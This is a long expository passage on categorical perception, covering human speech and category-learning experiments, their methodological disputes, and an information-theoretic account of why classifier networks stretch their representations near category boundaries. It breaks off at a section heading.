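# Categorical perception as a framework for understanding representations in deep networks

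## Categorical perception in people: the effect, the tests and the dispute over it

In categorical perception, people find it easier to distinguish two stimuli that lie on opposite sides of a category boundary, or close to it, than two that lie well inside one category, even when the physical difference is the same. Psychologists first described this for speech sounds in the 1950s, and have since reported it for colours, faces, musical pitch and made-up shapes that volunteers learned to sort in a laboratory. Goldstone and Hendrickson (2009), in *Categorical perception*, illustrate it with the rainbow, where wavelength changes smoothly from top to bottom but people see about seven bands of colour. Harnad (2003), in *Categorical Perception*, describes the effect more broadly as a "warping" of perceived similarity that compresses some things into one category and separates others into different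 ones. He says the warping can be inborn or learned.

Artificial neural networks, programs that learn from examples to sort images, sounds or text, form categories too. Laurent Bonnasse-Gahot and Jean-Pierre Nadal have argued that any system optimised to classify should show the same effect in its internal representation, and they and others have looked for it. The central idea and many of the methods of this work come from psychology, where researchers have long disputed what the methods measure. A stretch near a category boundary is evidence that learning the categories caused it only if nothing else could have. In people, the stimuli, the ear, the habits of a language or the task could also cause it.

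### The Haskins experiment

In 1957 Liberman et al. of Haskins Laboratories, an American speech research centre, started from the observation that listeners hear many acoustically different sounds as the same phoneme, a unit of sound such as b or d that distinguishes one word from another. Some of these sounds lie on a continuum, a series of stimuli that changes step by step until the listener hears d instead of b. The group asked whether listeners can discriminate two sounds better when they lie on opposite sides of the phoneme boundary than when they lie within one phoneme, if the acoustic differences are similar. They expected that listeners could, partly because of the common experience of people learning a new language.

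The group made fourteen synthetic syllables, in equal steps from /be/ through /de/ to /ge/. The syllables differed only in the direction and extent of the second-formant transition. A formant is a band of frequencies that the vocal tract amplifies, and the transition is the quick shift in that band's frequency as the mouth moves from the consonant into the vowel.

Listeners did two tasks with these syllables. In the identification task, they heard one syllable and named its consonant. Goldstone and Hendrickson describe listeners switching rapidly from /be/ to /de/ around the fourth stimulus, and from /de/ to /ge/ around the ninth and tenth. In the discrimination task, called ABX, listeners heard two syllables, A and B, that were one, two or three steps apart on the continuum. They then heard a third, X, and said which of the two it was identical to. Guessing gives 50 per cent correct. Accuracy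 rose with the number of steps, but at each separation it also tended to peak near the places where the labels changed. Liberman et al. concluded that an adult English speaker's phoneme categories influence which differences the speaker can hear.

The peaks were surprising because most simple continua have none. For loudness, the smallest difference that people notice is roughly a constant fraction of the sound's intensity (Weber's law), and people can tell apart many more levels than they can reliably name. Speech seemed to break both regularities. The same laboratory soon found a similar pattern for voice onset time, the delay between the release of a consonant and the start of vibration in the vocal folds, which separates b from p. Later measurements put the boundary at about 25 milliseconds on a continuum from /ba/ to /pa/, about 35 for /da/ to /ta/ and about 42 for /ga/ to /ka/, so listeners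 were not simply dividing the range they heard in half. The effect was much weaker for long, steady vowels than for consonants.

### Predicting discrimination from labels

The Haskins group proposed that a listener might produce such peaks by keeping only the label of each sound. On an ABX trial, she would silently label A, then B, then X. She would answer according to the label of X if A and B had received different labels, and guess if they had received the same one.

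Take two categories, and let p1 be the chance that she gives stimulus A the first label and p2 the chance that she gives it to stimulus B. With probability p1(1 − p2) she labels the pair "first, second", and her chance of then being right is ½[1 + (p1 − p2)]. With probability p2(1 − p1) she labels it the other way round, and her chance of being right falls to ½[1 − (p1 − p2)]. In all other cases she is right half the time. Adding these up gives

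P(correct) = ½[1 + (p1 − p2)²].

If she gives A the first label nine times in ten and B one time in ten, the difference is 0.8, its square is 0.64, and she should answer 82 per cent of trials correctly. If both stimuli lie inside the category and get the first label with probabilities 0.95 and 0.90, the difference is 0.05, its square is 0.0025, and her predicted score is 50.1 per cent, about chance. Because the formula squares the difference, even moderate differences in labelling raise the predicted score only a little. Probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, for example, give 58 per cent. For a steep identification curve, the formula therefore predicts a narrow discrimination peak at the boundary and near-chance performance everywhere else.

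Even in the earliest experiments, listeners discriminated between sounds better than the formula predicted. The observed curves had roughly the predicted shape and peaked in roughly the predicted places, but they were higher almost everywhere, including within categories. Listeners evidently retained some information about the sound besides its label.

This gap led to two definitions of categorical perception. Under the strong definition, perception is categorical when people discriminate only by using labels, so that identification fully predicts discrimination. No experiment has met that standard. The weak definition requires only a discrimination peak, meaning that people discriminate better across the boundary than within a category when the physical distance is equal. Goldstone and Hendrickson give the weak version as the working definition in psychology and note that the strong relation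 is rarely found in data. Some phoneticians would like a different term for the weak version, since "categorical perception" suggests an explanation as well as a finding. *Internal structure of intonational categories* (2023) uses "phoneme boundary effect" for the peak alone, leaving open whether labelling produces it.

Fujisaki and Kawashima tried to model the gap around 1970 by proposing two routes from sound to decision. A listener first compares the labels of the sounds. If the labels agree, she consults a continuous memory of the sounds, which fades quickly, and guesses only if that memory doesn't settle the matter. Macmillan, Kaplan and Creelman objected in 1977 that the continuous route could do everything the labels did, so the label route was unnecessary. They recast the question in signal detection theory, which treats each stimulus as producing a noisy inner value and each decision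 as a comparison of that value with a criterion. The theory separates sensitivity, written d′, from bias. In the simplest case, d′ is the distance between the average inner values for two stimuli, in units of the noise, while bias depends on where the person puts the criterion. They defined perception as categorical when the d′ from identification equals the d′ from discrimination, which can happen even without a peak in discrimination.

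### Learned, or already there?

Even a genuine peak in discrimination at a phoneme boundary does not show that learning the phonemes caused it. In 1978, Kuhl and Miller trained four chinchillas to respond differently to the two ends of a voice-onset-time continuum, at 0 and 80 milliseconds, and then played them the sounds in between. The chinchillas' boundaries did not differ significantly from those of four human listeners, though their curves were slightly less steep. Kuhl and Padden later found that macaques discriminated better at the phoneme boundaries. Others have had difficulty replicating the chinchilla result, but it fits with findings that infants at four months already show heightened sensitivity in the same regions as adults. One explanation is that the phoneme boundaries of human languages may have formed where mammalian hearing was already sharp.

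Learning still affects categorical perception. When two sounds fall on opposite sides of a phoneme boundary in one language but not in another, speakers of the first language can generally tell them apart more easily. English speakers who practise a foreign contrast begin to perceive it categorically, and expert musicians, unlike novices, perceive pitch categorically. But comparisons between groups of speakers leave much uncontrolled, because the groups have had a lifetime of different listening experience. A cleaner test is to teach people invented categories and then measure their discrimination.

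*Influences of categorization on perceptual discrimination* (Goldstone, 1994) reports four experiments on whether learning categories changes how well people tell stimuli apart. In the design that reviewers usually describe, the stimuli were sixteen squares, one for each combination of four sizes and four brightnesses. Some participants learned to sort them into two categories by brightness, with levels 1 and 2 in one category and levels 3 and 4 in the other. Others learned to sort the same squares by size, and a control group had no category training. All participants then saw pairs of squares, either the same square twice or two neighbours in the four-by-four grid, and judged whether the two were identical. People who had sorted by brightness were more accurate on differences in brightness than people who had sorted by size and than the controls. The gain extended along the whole dimension,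 but it was greatest between levels 2 and 3, which the learned boundary separated.

Every group judged the same squares, so unevenness in the squares cannot explain the difference between groups. How much of the gain is perceptual remains uncertain. A participant who has learned that level 2 is an A and level 3 is a B can answer "different" by comparing the letters, which would raise accuracy at the boundary without changing how bright the squares look. Comparing letters cannot help with levels 1 and 2, which share a letter, so the gain there must have another source, perhaps greater attention to brightness in general. But a general improvement in judging brightness is not categorical perception. The gain at the boundary matters most for the concept, and labelling could explain it most easily.

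Goldstone also looked for the opposite change, a loss of sensitivity to differences between things that people had learned to group together. He found one case with separable dimensions, such as size and brightness, which people can attend to one at a time. He found none with integral dimensions, such as the brightness and saturation of a colour, which people tend to perceive as a whole. He never found it along the dimension that participants had sorted by, where learning expanded differences without compressing any. Livingston and colleagues later obtained nearly the reverse with complex drawings resembling biological cells, where training mostly made members of a category harder to tell apart. Learning can evidently expand differences at the category boundary or compress them within the category, so an experiment that measures only one of these changes may miss the effect.

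Studies of colours, faces and animals have given similar results, with similar complications. People are better at remembering which of two colours they have just seen when the two have different names, and people from cultures that divide colours differently show matching differences in memory and sensitivity. But doing a verbal task at the same time can remove the advantage, which Goldstone and Hendrickson take to mean that some of the influence comes from labelling the colours on the spot rather than from a lasting change in how people see them. Levin and Beale found categorical perception along series of images that blended one realistic face into another. Four later experiments found none for unfamiliar faces, and raised the possibility that a distinctive face at one end of a series makes equal physical steps look unequal, which would mimic the effect. Members of a culture whose language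 has terms for the patterns on animals' coats also show categorical perception of those patterns.

### The case against the classic reading

Dominic Massaro, a psychologist and longtime critic of the Haskins account, argued in 1987 that researchers had mistaken categorising for categorical perception. He pointed out that we should expect a steep identification curve even if perception is fully continuous.

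A small calculation supports his argument. Suppose that four sounds produce average inner values of −3, −1, 1 and 3, each with random noise of standard deviation 1, and that the listener says "p" whenever the value exceeds zero. She will say "p" to the four sounds on about 0.1, 16, 84 and 99.9 per cent of trials, a steep curve. Yet neighbouring sounds are always two units apart, so her sensitivity is uniform and nothing has been stretched. If she does the ABX task by comparing labels, the Haskins formula gives 73 per cent correct for the middle pair and 51 per cent for the pairs on either side, a discrimination peak that comes entirely from her decision rule.

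Whether listeners compare labels depends on the task. ABX encourages this because listeners must hold two sounds in memory while waiting for a third. Labels last longer in memory than sounds do, so the longer listeners have to remember the sounds, the better their labels predict their discrimination. *Grouping in object recognition* (2009) cites an experiment that removed this memory demand. Listeners heard a single sound on each trial and said which of two it was, and the two alternatives stayed the same throughout a block. The smallest difference in voice onset time that they could detect became much smaller, and it was unrelated to the category boundaries of their language.

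Schouten, Gerrits and van Hessen (2003), in *The end of categorical perception as we know it*, argued that some discrimination tasks bias listeners by making them rely heavily on a subjective criterion. One example is two-interval forced choice, in which the listener hears two sounds and decides which order they came in. If the stimuli are natural enough, discrimination in such a task can look almost perfectly categorical. When they presented the same stimuli in a much less biasing task, discrimination had no relation to how listeners classified the sounds, and there was no peak at the phoneme boundary. They concluded that the traditional experiment measures the bias built into its discrimination task. This result is more damaging than the old gap between prediction and data because it undermines the weak definition of categorical perception as well as the strong one.

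Other studies avoid discrimination tasks and look for traces of fine detail while people understand words. *Moving away from deficiency models* (2022) reviews evidence from priming, rating scales, eye movements and electrical responses of the brain, all of which indicates that categories are graded internally. In one of the eye-movement experiments, people heard a word somewhere on a continuum from *beach* to *peach* and clicked on the matching picture. Even on trials where they clicked on the beach, they looked at the peach more when the voice onset time was 10 milliseconds than when it was 0. The difference between two sounds identified as the same word had therefore still reached the process that chose the word.

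In *The myth of categorical perception*, McMurray (2022) argues that speech scientists need a different understanding of their most basic procedure, identification along a continuum, and that this change matters for research on language and hearing disorders, development and multilingualism.

His complaint about identification deserves as much attention as his better-known complaints about discrimination. Suppose a listener presses the "p" button on 70 per cent of trials for a sound in the middle of a continuum. She may hear it every time as somewhat more like p than b, or she may hear a clear p on seven trials out of ten and a clear b on the other three. The two-button task gives the same figure in both cases. *The consistency of categorization-consistency in speech perception* (2025) explains that researchers have therefore usually read a shallow identification slope as a sign of noise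 when it could equally reflect finely graded categories. A scale on which listeners mark any point between b and p can separate the two cases, since a graded listener's marks for one sound cluster together and a noisy listener's marks scatter.

*Longitudinal Changes in the Structure of Speech Categorization Across School Age Years* (2025) reports that schoolchildren's speech categorization becomes more gradient and more consistent as they grow. In two-button tasks, older children produce steeper curves than younger ones, which seemed to show that speech categories sharpen with age. The 2025 results suggest instead that the curves steepen because responses become less noisy.

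### What the defenders reply

The oldest reply is that listeners have both a continuous and a categorical mode of perception and use whichever the situation favours. *Neural Decoding Reveals Concurrent Phonemic and Subphonemic Representations of Speech Across Tasks* (2021) describes this compromise. The two-mode view fits nearly all the findings above but predicts rather little about any one of them.

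*Hearing in categories and speech perception at the “cocktail party”* (2025) offers a more pointed reply, arguing that hearing speech as categories helps listeners in noisy rooms because they can discard much of the irrelevant variation in the sound and keep a more abstract code. If so, weak sensitivity within a category would be a useful adaptation rather than a by-product of a bad experiment. The argument is plausible, but showing that categorical hearing is useful doesn't by itself show that the classic discrimination task measures it.

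Listeners also differ in how they represent speech. According to *Consistency in phonetic categorization predicts successful speech-in-noise perception* (2025), some represent it fairly continuously, while others strongly warp the sounds onto separate categories. But the title links good hearing in noise to consistency, which is how regularly a listener gives the same sound the same answer. Researchers still disagree about whether consistency and gradiency are independent. If they are, the advantage in noise may come more from low variability than from sharp boundaries, which would somewhat weaken the usefulness argument.

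Work on colour has raised doubt about the boundaries themselves. *Swiping colors in virtual reality* (2026) tested how stable the borders between colours are and found that observers' borders partly shifted. The same partial shift appeared when observers judged only greens, a range with no category boundary, so a category boundary cannot be producing the shift. This counts against the explanation that each observer had a fixed inner boundary and adjusted a criterion around it.

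The human evidence refutes the strong definition. Its support for the weak definition is mixed, because the discrimination peak is easy to obtain in some tasks and vanishes in others. The best evidence that learning categories changes discrimination comes from training experiments with control groups, but even there it is hard to tell whether participants perceive the stimuli differently or are silently labelling them.

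### Layers, activity patterns and output probabilities

Researchers can study categorical perception more directly in a neural network than in people, because they can read its internal activity without giving it a discrimination task.

A network has many simple units arranged in layers. Each unit holds a number, its activity. The first layer receives the stimulus as a list of numbers, for instance the brightness of every pixel in an image. In the simplest kind of network, each unit in the next layer multiplies the numbers from the previous layer by a set of weights, adds up the results and passes the total through a fixed function, often one that turns negative totals into zero. Each later layer does the same, and the last one gives the answer. The activities of all the units in a layer form an activity pattern, which is the layer's representation of the stimulus. A layer with 500 units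 represents each image as a list of 500 numbers, or equivalently as a point in a space of 500 dimensions. The more similar the lists for two images are, the closer together the images are in that layer.

The last layer of a classifier has one unit for each category. The softmax function turns the activities of these units into probabilities, which are positive and sum to one. With two categories and activities of 2 and 0, the probabilities are 0.88 and 0.12.

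At the start the weights are random, so the probabilities carry no information about the stimulus's category. The training program gives the network a labeled stimulus, computes a penalty that grows as the probability of the correct category shrinks, and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the penalty. In the example the penalty, the negative logarithm of the correct category's probability, would be 0.13 if the first category were correct and 2.13 if the second were. After many thousands of adjustments the network usually assigns high probability to the correct category, even for new stimuli. The penalty depends only on the output probabilities, so training does not directly reward the network for pushing apart the activity patterns of two stimuli near a boundary or drawing together those of two stimuli inside a category.

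A researcher can test identification in such a system by feeding in a continuum of stimuli one step at a time and recording the output probability of one category. This produces a curve like those of the Haskins listeners. The natural counterpart of discrimination is the distance between the activity patterns that two neighbouring stimuli evoke in a given layer.

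## Why optimal classification should stretch a representation near category boundaries

The training penalty depends only on a network's output probabilities, so if training stretches a hidden layer near a category boundary, the stretch must improve those probabilities. Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal explain the improvement in terms of noise. When a layer's activity varies at random from one presentation of a stimulus to the next, its pattern for one stimulus can resemble the usual pattern for a neighbouring one. This confusion is harmless well inside a category, where both stimuli belong to the same category, but near a boundary it can change the answer. A system that can suppress only a limited amount of noise therefore classifies best when its activity changes quickly near the boundary, even if stimuli elsewhere remain easy to confuse.

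In 2008, Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal modelled a simplified brain circuit, in which one layer of many noisy cells encodes a stimulus that varies along a few known dimensions, and derived the theory's central formula. In 2012 they added the read-out and worked out how accurately the next layer can estimate the probability of each category from this noisy activity. *Categorical perception: A groundwork for deep learning* (2022) summarises both results and looks for the predicted effect in trained networks. The 2008 model took the relevant dimensions as given, but a deep network has to find them. A short workshop paper, *Information theoretic study of the neural geometry induced by category learning* (2023), first addressed that difference. *Category learning in deep neural networks* (2025) addresses it at length and also covers stimuli that vary along several dimensions at once.

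### From the training penalty to information about the category

The theory concerns categories that overlap, so that some stimuli could belong to either. For a stimulus s, the true answer is then a set of probabilities, P(y|s), one for each category y. The network turns s into a noisy activity pattern r in its last hidden layer and computes its output probabilities, g_y(r), from that pattern alone. Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal measure the error with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities lies from another:

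C(s, r) = Σ P(y|s) ln[P(y|s) / g_y(r)],

where the sum runs over the categories. The divergence is zero when the output matches the true probabilities and positive otherwise. Its average over all stimuli and all noise is the Bayes cost.

A training program never has access to the true probabilities. It has one label per stimulus, from which it computes the penalty described in the previous section, known as cross-entropy. With enough examples, the average penalty differs from the Bayes cost only by a constant:

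average cross-entropy = Bayes cost + H(Y|S).

H(Y|S) is the uncertainty about the category that remains when the stimulus is known exactly. Suppose a stimulus belongs to the first category 70 per cent of the time, and the network outputs 0.9 and 0.1. The average cross-entropy for that stimulus is 0.765. The lowest possible average is 0.611, which a network reaches by outputting 0.7 and 0.3. The difference, 0.154, is the stimulus's contribution to the Bayes cost. Since training cannot change how much the categories overlap, lowering the average cross-entropy lowers the Bayes cost by the same amount.

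The next step divides the Bayes cost between the hidden layers and the read-out, the network's last layer:

Bayes cost = [I(Y,S) − I(Y,R)] + D.

I(Y,S) is the mutual information between category and stimulus, the average amount by which learning the stimulus reduces uncertainty about the category. I(Y,R) is the same quantity for the activity pattern. D is the average divergence between the network's output and P(y|r), the best category probabilities that can be inferred from the pattern r.

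The bracket is the coding cost, the information about the category that the stimulus contains but the activity lacks. It cannot be negative, because processing cannot add information that the stimulus lacked. The data fix I(Y,S), so the hidden layers can reduce the coding cost only by raising I(Y,R). Brain theorists had earlier proposed that sensory systems maximise information, a principle known as infomax. Here the principle follows from the ordinary penalty for classification errors, so it does not have to be assumed.

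D is the decoding cost, which is zero when the read-out outputs exactly P(y|r). Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal treat the two costs as separate problems. The hidden layers should preserve as much information about the category as they can, and the read-out should bring its output as close as possible to P(y|r). This works if the read-out can compute P(y|r), but a typical read-out can only weight and add activities before it applies the softmax function. If that isn't enough, a hidden layer may have to give up some information to put the rest in a form that the read-out can use, and the two problems are then no longer fully separate.

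### Two measures of sensitivity

Nothing so far concerns geometry. That comes in with the assumption that the layer responds to a few underlying features of the stimulus rather than to every pixel separately. Take a single feature x, such as position along a continuum. If the layer has many cells, its activity pins x down closely, and

I(Y,R) = I(Y,X) − ½ ∫ [F_cat(x) / F_code(x)] p(x) dx,

where p(x) is how often each value of x occurs. The first term is the information about the category that the feature itself carries, and training can raise it by finding a better feature. The second term is what noise in the layer takes away.

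F_cat, the categorical Fisher information, measures how sharply the probabilities of the categories change when x changes slightly:

F_cat(x) = Σ P′(y|x)² / P(y|x),

where the prime denotes the rate of change with x. It is close to zero well inside a category, where the probabilities are nearly flat, and large near a boundary. It depends only on the categories and the feature, so every network with the same feature has the same F_cat.

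F_code, the neural Fisher information, measures how sharply the layer's noisy activity changes. In general it is the average of −∂² ln P(r|x)/∂x² over the noise. The expression is simpler if each cell i has a mean activity f_i(x) plus independent Gaussian noise of variance σ²:

F_code(x) = Σ f_i′(x)² / σ².

F_code thus grows when the cells' responses are steeper, when there are more cells or when there is less noise.

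The formal proof approximates an integral by its value near a sharp peak, but the ratio also follows from a shorter, informal argument. By the Cramér–Rao bound, no unbiased estimate of x from the activity can have a variance below 1/F_code, and with many cells the best estimate comes close to that limit. Mistaking x for x + δ replaces the right probabilities with slightly wrong ones, and the divergence between them is about ½F_cat δ². Replacing δ² with its average, about 1/F_code, gives an average loss of about ½F_cat/F_code. An appendix to the 2025 paper also starts from the Cramér–Rao bound and derives the same expression as a lower limit on the Bayes cost.

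The loss is small if F_code is large wherever F_cat is large. F_code also has a direct meaning in psychology, since an observer who makes the best use of the activity can tell x from x + δx with sensitivity

d′ = |δx| √F_code(x).

A layer with a high F_code near a boundary would therefore make equal steps of x easier to discriminate there than inside a category. This is the discrimination peak in the weak definition of categorical perception, and it does not require comparing labels.

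The 2022 paper uses this to reinterpret the gap between the Haskins formula and the data. A listener who had only labels would resemble a network that discriminated using its output layer alone. If discrimination instead draws on the layer before the output, performance should peak at the boundary but stay above chance within categories, as it does in people. This explanation assumes that listeners use the same stage of processing to discriminate sounds as to name them, and it doesn't account for the tasks in which Schouten and colleagues found no peak.

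### A worked example

In a simple example, two equally common categories have Gaussian distributions along one dimension x, with means −0.5 and 0.5 and variance 0.25. The boundary lies at x = 0, where the categories are equally likely. The log odds of the right-hand category, the logarithm of the ratio of its probability to the other's, are 4x, so its probability P is 1/(1 + e^(−4x)). With two categories, F_cat equals P(1 − P) times the squared slope of the log odds. The slope here is 4, so F_cat is 16P(1 − P).

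| x | P | F_cat | Relative d′ if F_code follows F_cat | Relative d′ if F_code follows √F_cat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 4.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.88 | 1.68 | 0.65 | 0.81 |
| 1 | 0.98 | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.52 |

A small step at the boundary is about 3.8 times as discriminable as the same step at x = 1 if F_code is proportional to F_cat, and about 1.9 times as discriminable if F_code is proportional to the square root of F_cat. Which relation is right depends on what limits the network, because without any limit the best solution would be to raise F_code everywhere.

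The 2012 result about the read-out shows that, with an optimal read-out, the variance of an output probability is P′(y|x)²/F_code. In the same example, P changes at a rate of 1 per unit of x at the boundary but only 0.07 at x = 1. If the layer were equally sensitive everywhere, noise would therefore shift the output about 14 times as far at the boundary as at x = 1, and a shift at the boundary is the most likely to turn a right answer into a wrong one.

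The example also shows that the effect depends on noise. Imagine a hidden layer with one noiseless unit whose activity equals x. The read-out can multiply that activity by 2 for one category and by −2 for the other, and the softmax function then gives exactly the right probabilities. This layer spaces the stimuli evenly and has a Bayes cost of zero. Stretching it near the boundary would not improve classification, because noiseless activity carries the same information under any one-to-one change of spacing. The claim that a system optimised to classify must show categorical perception therefore applies only to systems with noisy activity and limited sensitivity.

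Even with noise, the benefit of stretching can be slight. Suppose the average F_code is 100, which lets an observer estimate x to within about 0.1. The feature carries about 0.34 nats of information about the category (a nat is the unit of information based on natural logarithms). By the formula, an evenly sensitive layer loses 0.0090 nats to noise, and the best stretched layer with the same average F_code loses 0.0074. Stretching removes about 18 per cent of the loss, but this saves only about half a per cent of the available information. Doubling the number of cells would halve both losses, so the benefit shrinks as layers grow wider and the formula becomes more accurate. A small benefit can still shape a representation if nothing opposes it, but other effects of training could easily be larger.

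### What sets the size of the stretch

Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal consider a family of limits in which the average of F_code raised to some power α has to stay fixed. The loss is then smallest when

F_code ∝ F_cat^(1/(1+α)).

Fixing the average of F_code means α = 1, which gives the square-root relation and the ratio of 1.9. As α approaches zero, the relation approaches proportionality and the ratio approaches 3.8. For α = 3, the ratio would fall to about 1.4. The peak is in the same place for every positive α, so the theory predicts the direction of the effect, but its size depends on the constraint. Some constraints would make F_code jump at some distance from the boundary, though the authors consider such cases unlikely.

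Training an ordinary network involves limits on the weights, the range of each unit's activity and the training time, but no explicit limit on F_code. Together, these limits may constrain F_code in a complicated way that is hard to work out. Finding a peak in F_code near the boundary is therefore a fairly easy test to pass. It confirms the direction of the effect expected under all these constraints, but gives little evidence about whether the network is close to the optimum.

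The frequency of the stimuli could also matter. It drops out of the calculations above because the constraint and the loss both weight each stimulus by how often it occurs. If the network instead had a fixed total of F_code to spread along the continuum, regardless of how common each stimulus was, the best F_code would be proportional to √(F_cat × p). The ratio in the worked example would then be about 2.3, since stimuli near 0 are roughly twice as common in that example as stimuli near 1. Part of the peak in F_code would therefore reflect frequency rather than the categories.

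The information bottleneck, a related theory that Tishby, Pereira and Bialek introduced around 1999, supplies one possible constraint. It holds that a good representation R should keep information about the category Y and discard everything else about the stimulus S. It minimises I(S,R) − βI(Y,R), where β sets how much the category matters relative to compression. The workshop paper describes this approach and that of Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal as roughly dual. Tishby and colleagues start from a trade-off between two amounts of information and derive the Kullback–Leibler divergence as the measure of error, while Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal start from that divergence and find that minimising it involves maximising information. Their cost function also includes the read-out, and it matches the bottleneck only when β is so large that compression carries no weight. If they add the bottleneck's penalty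 on information about the stimulus as a constraint, F_code is proportional to F_cat at the optimum. The 2025 paper adds that β must then grow as the noise shrinks, or the optimisation has no solution. Cross-entropy alone never rewards a network for compressing detail within a category, and such detail disappears only if keeping it uses up something that the boundary needs more.

### Simulations with one and two dimensions

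The first simulation in the 2022 paper used the same two categories as the worked example. The network had one hidden layer of 128 sigmoid units, and Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal multiplied each unit's activity by a random factor with mean 1 and standard deviation 1. After training, they measured the distance between the activity patterns of neighbouring stimuli, evenly spaced along x, and found that it was greatest at the boundary.

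They also tested the effect of noise directly. For each stimulus they generated 10,000 noisy activity patterns, and for each pattern they searched for the input whose noise-free activity matched it most closely. These reconstructed inputs show which stimuli the noise makes the layer confuse. The reconstructed inputs varied least near the boundary, so the inverse of their variance peaked there, as the Cramér–Rao bound would suggest if F_code had a peak there.

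The paper shows this network only after training. The boundary lies at x = 0, where a sigmoid unit with no offset is also steepest, so the shape of the units could contribute to the peak whatever categories the network had learned. Comparing this network with an untrained one, or with one trained with the boundary somewhere else, would separate the effect of the units' shape from the effect of learning the categories.

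The two-dimensional simulation comes closer to doing so because it follows one network through training. The categories were round Gaussian clouds centred at (−0.5, −0.5) and (0.5, 0.5), again with variance 0.25 in each direction. The hidden layer had 128 ReLU units, each silenced at random with probability 0.2. Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal reconstructed inputs from 100 noisy patterns for each of 25 stimuli on a grid, after 1, 4 and 20 passes through the training data. As training went on, the reconstructed inputs drew closer together near the boundary. The remaining scatter ran mostly parallel to the boundary, a direction in which errors cannot change the category. The stimuli and the type of unit stayed the same, so neither can explain the change.

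### Several dimensions

When the feature space has more than one dimension, a layer can be sensitive to some changes but not others. F_cat and F_code are then matrices with one row and one column for each dimension. The loss to noise depends on the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of the product of F_cat and the inverse of F_code.

With two categories the matrix for F_cat is simple. Let L(x) be the log odds at the point x, and ∇L the direction in which L rises fastest, with a length equal to its slope. Then

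F_cat(x) = P(1 − P) ∇L ∇Lᵀ.

This matrix measures change in only one direction, that of ∇L, which Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal call the principal discriminant direction. It is perpendicular to the lines of constant category probability, so at the boundary it points straight across. F_cat is zero in the direction of these lines. With M categories in K dimensions, F_cat measures change in at most M − 1 independent directions, or K if that is smaller.

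The theory therefore predicts that the representation should stretch across a category boundary but not along it, which is the pattern of scatter in the two-dimensional simulation. This is a more demanding prediction than a peak in sensitivity along a single continuum, because a layer that had become more sensitive to every change near the boundary would produce the peak but not the difference between directions.

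To test this, they trained a network on three overlapping Gaussian categories in two dimensions. The workshop paper used one hidden layer of 32 sigmoid units, and the 2025 paper used two. The noise in each unit grew with the unit's activity, as it does in many biological neurons. Because the noise was independent across units, they could calculate F_code exactly by adding up the units' contributions. After training, F_code was largest along the boundaries, and the direction of greatest sensitivity at each boundary was perpendicular to it. The 2025 paper also compares the network before training, after 10 passes through the data and after 100. During training, sensitivity in the weaker direction shrank relative to the stronger one, except where all three categories overlap, the only region where F_cat is sizeable in two directions.

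These results support the theory well, especially since the layer has only 32 units, but the agreement is qualitative. F_code and F_cat peak in the same regions and point in the same direction, but the paper does not estimate which power of F_cat the network's F_code follows. It also finds similar peaks in networks trained on handwritten digits.

### Why the peak can miss the boundary

Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal show that F_cat generally does not peak exactly at the boundary, where the categories are equally likely. F_cat is the product of P(1 − P), which always peaks at the boundary, and the squared slope of the log odds. If the categories have the same spread in every direction, the slope is constant and F_cat peaks at the boundary too, as in the worked example. If one category is more spread out, the slope varies and the peak shifts into the region where the more variable category is more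 likely.

Two Gaussian categories centred at −1 and 1 illustrate the shift between the boundary and the peak of F_cat. If the left-hand category has a standard deviation of 0.6 and the right-hand one 0.9, the boundary is at −0.09 and the peak at 0.005, a shift of about 5 per cent of the distance between the centres. If the standard deviations are 1 and 2, the boundary is at 0.24 and the peak at 0.81, where the right-hand category is about 72 per cent likely. For categories of fairly similar shape, the shift is roughly inversely proportional to the cube of the slope of the log odds at the boundary, so it is tiny when the categories barely overlap.

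The paper describes the displacement as typically small, which is true for compact categories. In the second case it exceeds a quarter of the distance between the centres, which a researcher could easily detect. If sensitivity along a continuum peaks a few steps away from the point where the output crosses 50 per cent, the result can agree with the theory only if the peak is shifted towards the more variable category. Checking that requires an estimate of F_cat, which is hard to obtain for real images. Without that estimate, allowing for a displacement mainly makes it easier to count a misplaced peak as a success.

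### Where the assumptions might fail

The derivation requires categories that overlap. If every stimulus belonged to one category with certainty, the probabilities would all be 0 or 1, F_cat would be zero wherever there were stimuli, and the formula would predict no stretching. Most photographs of cats and dogs are close to this case. A researcher can create ambiguous images by morphing one animal into the other, but the loss in the formula weights each stimulus by how often it occurs, so the theory makes no direct prediction about images that never occur in training. If a network trained only on ordinary images stretches its representation along a morphed continuum, the stretching must come from how it generalises from those images.

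The formula holds when the features have few relevant dimensions compared with the number of cells in the layer, so that x can be estimated accurately from the activity. F_code must also exist, be invertible and grow in proportion to the number of cells, which rules out some kinds of correlated noise. The authors expect the qualitative result to hold more widely, and they prove that for a single cell with weak non-Gaussian noise, the loss takes the same form apart from a constant factor.

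When noise is correlated across cells, F_code depends on the size of the noise, its pattern across cells and the steepness of the cells' responses, and a network could raise F_code near a boundary by adjusting any of these. Comparing only average activity patterns would miss changes to the noise. Dropout, which randomly disturbs units, often adds noise during training, but many trained classifiers have none during testing. F_code is infinite for a noiseless layer, so studies of such networks usually measure a distance between activity patterns instead.

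The theory also describes an optimum for the full distribution of stimuli, which assumes unlimited examples, while real training uses a finite set and eventually stops. The argument for stretching concerns the network's output probabilities, which can remain inaccurate long after it classifies nearly every stimulus correctly. The simulations suggest that training gets close enough to the optimum for stretching to appear in small problems.

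The mutual information does not depend on how one measures x. Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal point out that the same trained layer can be described in two equally valid ways. Either the underlying feature changes evenly along a continuum and the cells respond more steeply at the boundary, or the feature itself changes faster at the boundary and the cells respond evenly to it. Both describe the same sensitivity to the stimulus, so the layer is stretched only relative to the spacing of the stimuli. If the steps of a continuum are already larger near the boundary, a layer that only copies its input will have a peak there too.

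## Other theories of where a representation stretches

Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal derive stretching from the goal of naming categories despite noisy activity. Theories that start from other goals or obstacles make predictions that only partly agree with theirs. Work on the geometry of classifiers also predicts a stretch at the boundary, but for reasons that don't depend on noise. Studies of very long training have found strong compression within categories. One theory of sensory coding predicts the finest resolution where stimuli are most common, which is often the middle of a category. An account of vowel perception explains warped judgements without any uneven encoding.

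### Magnifying the boundary on purpose

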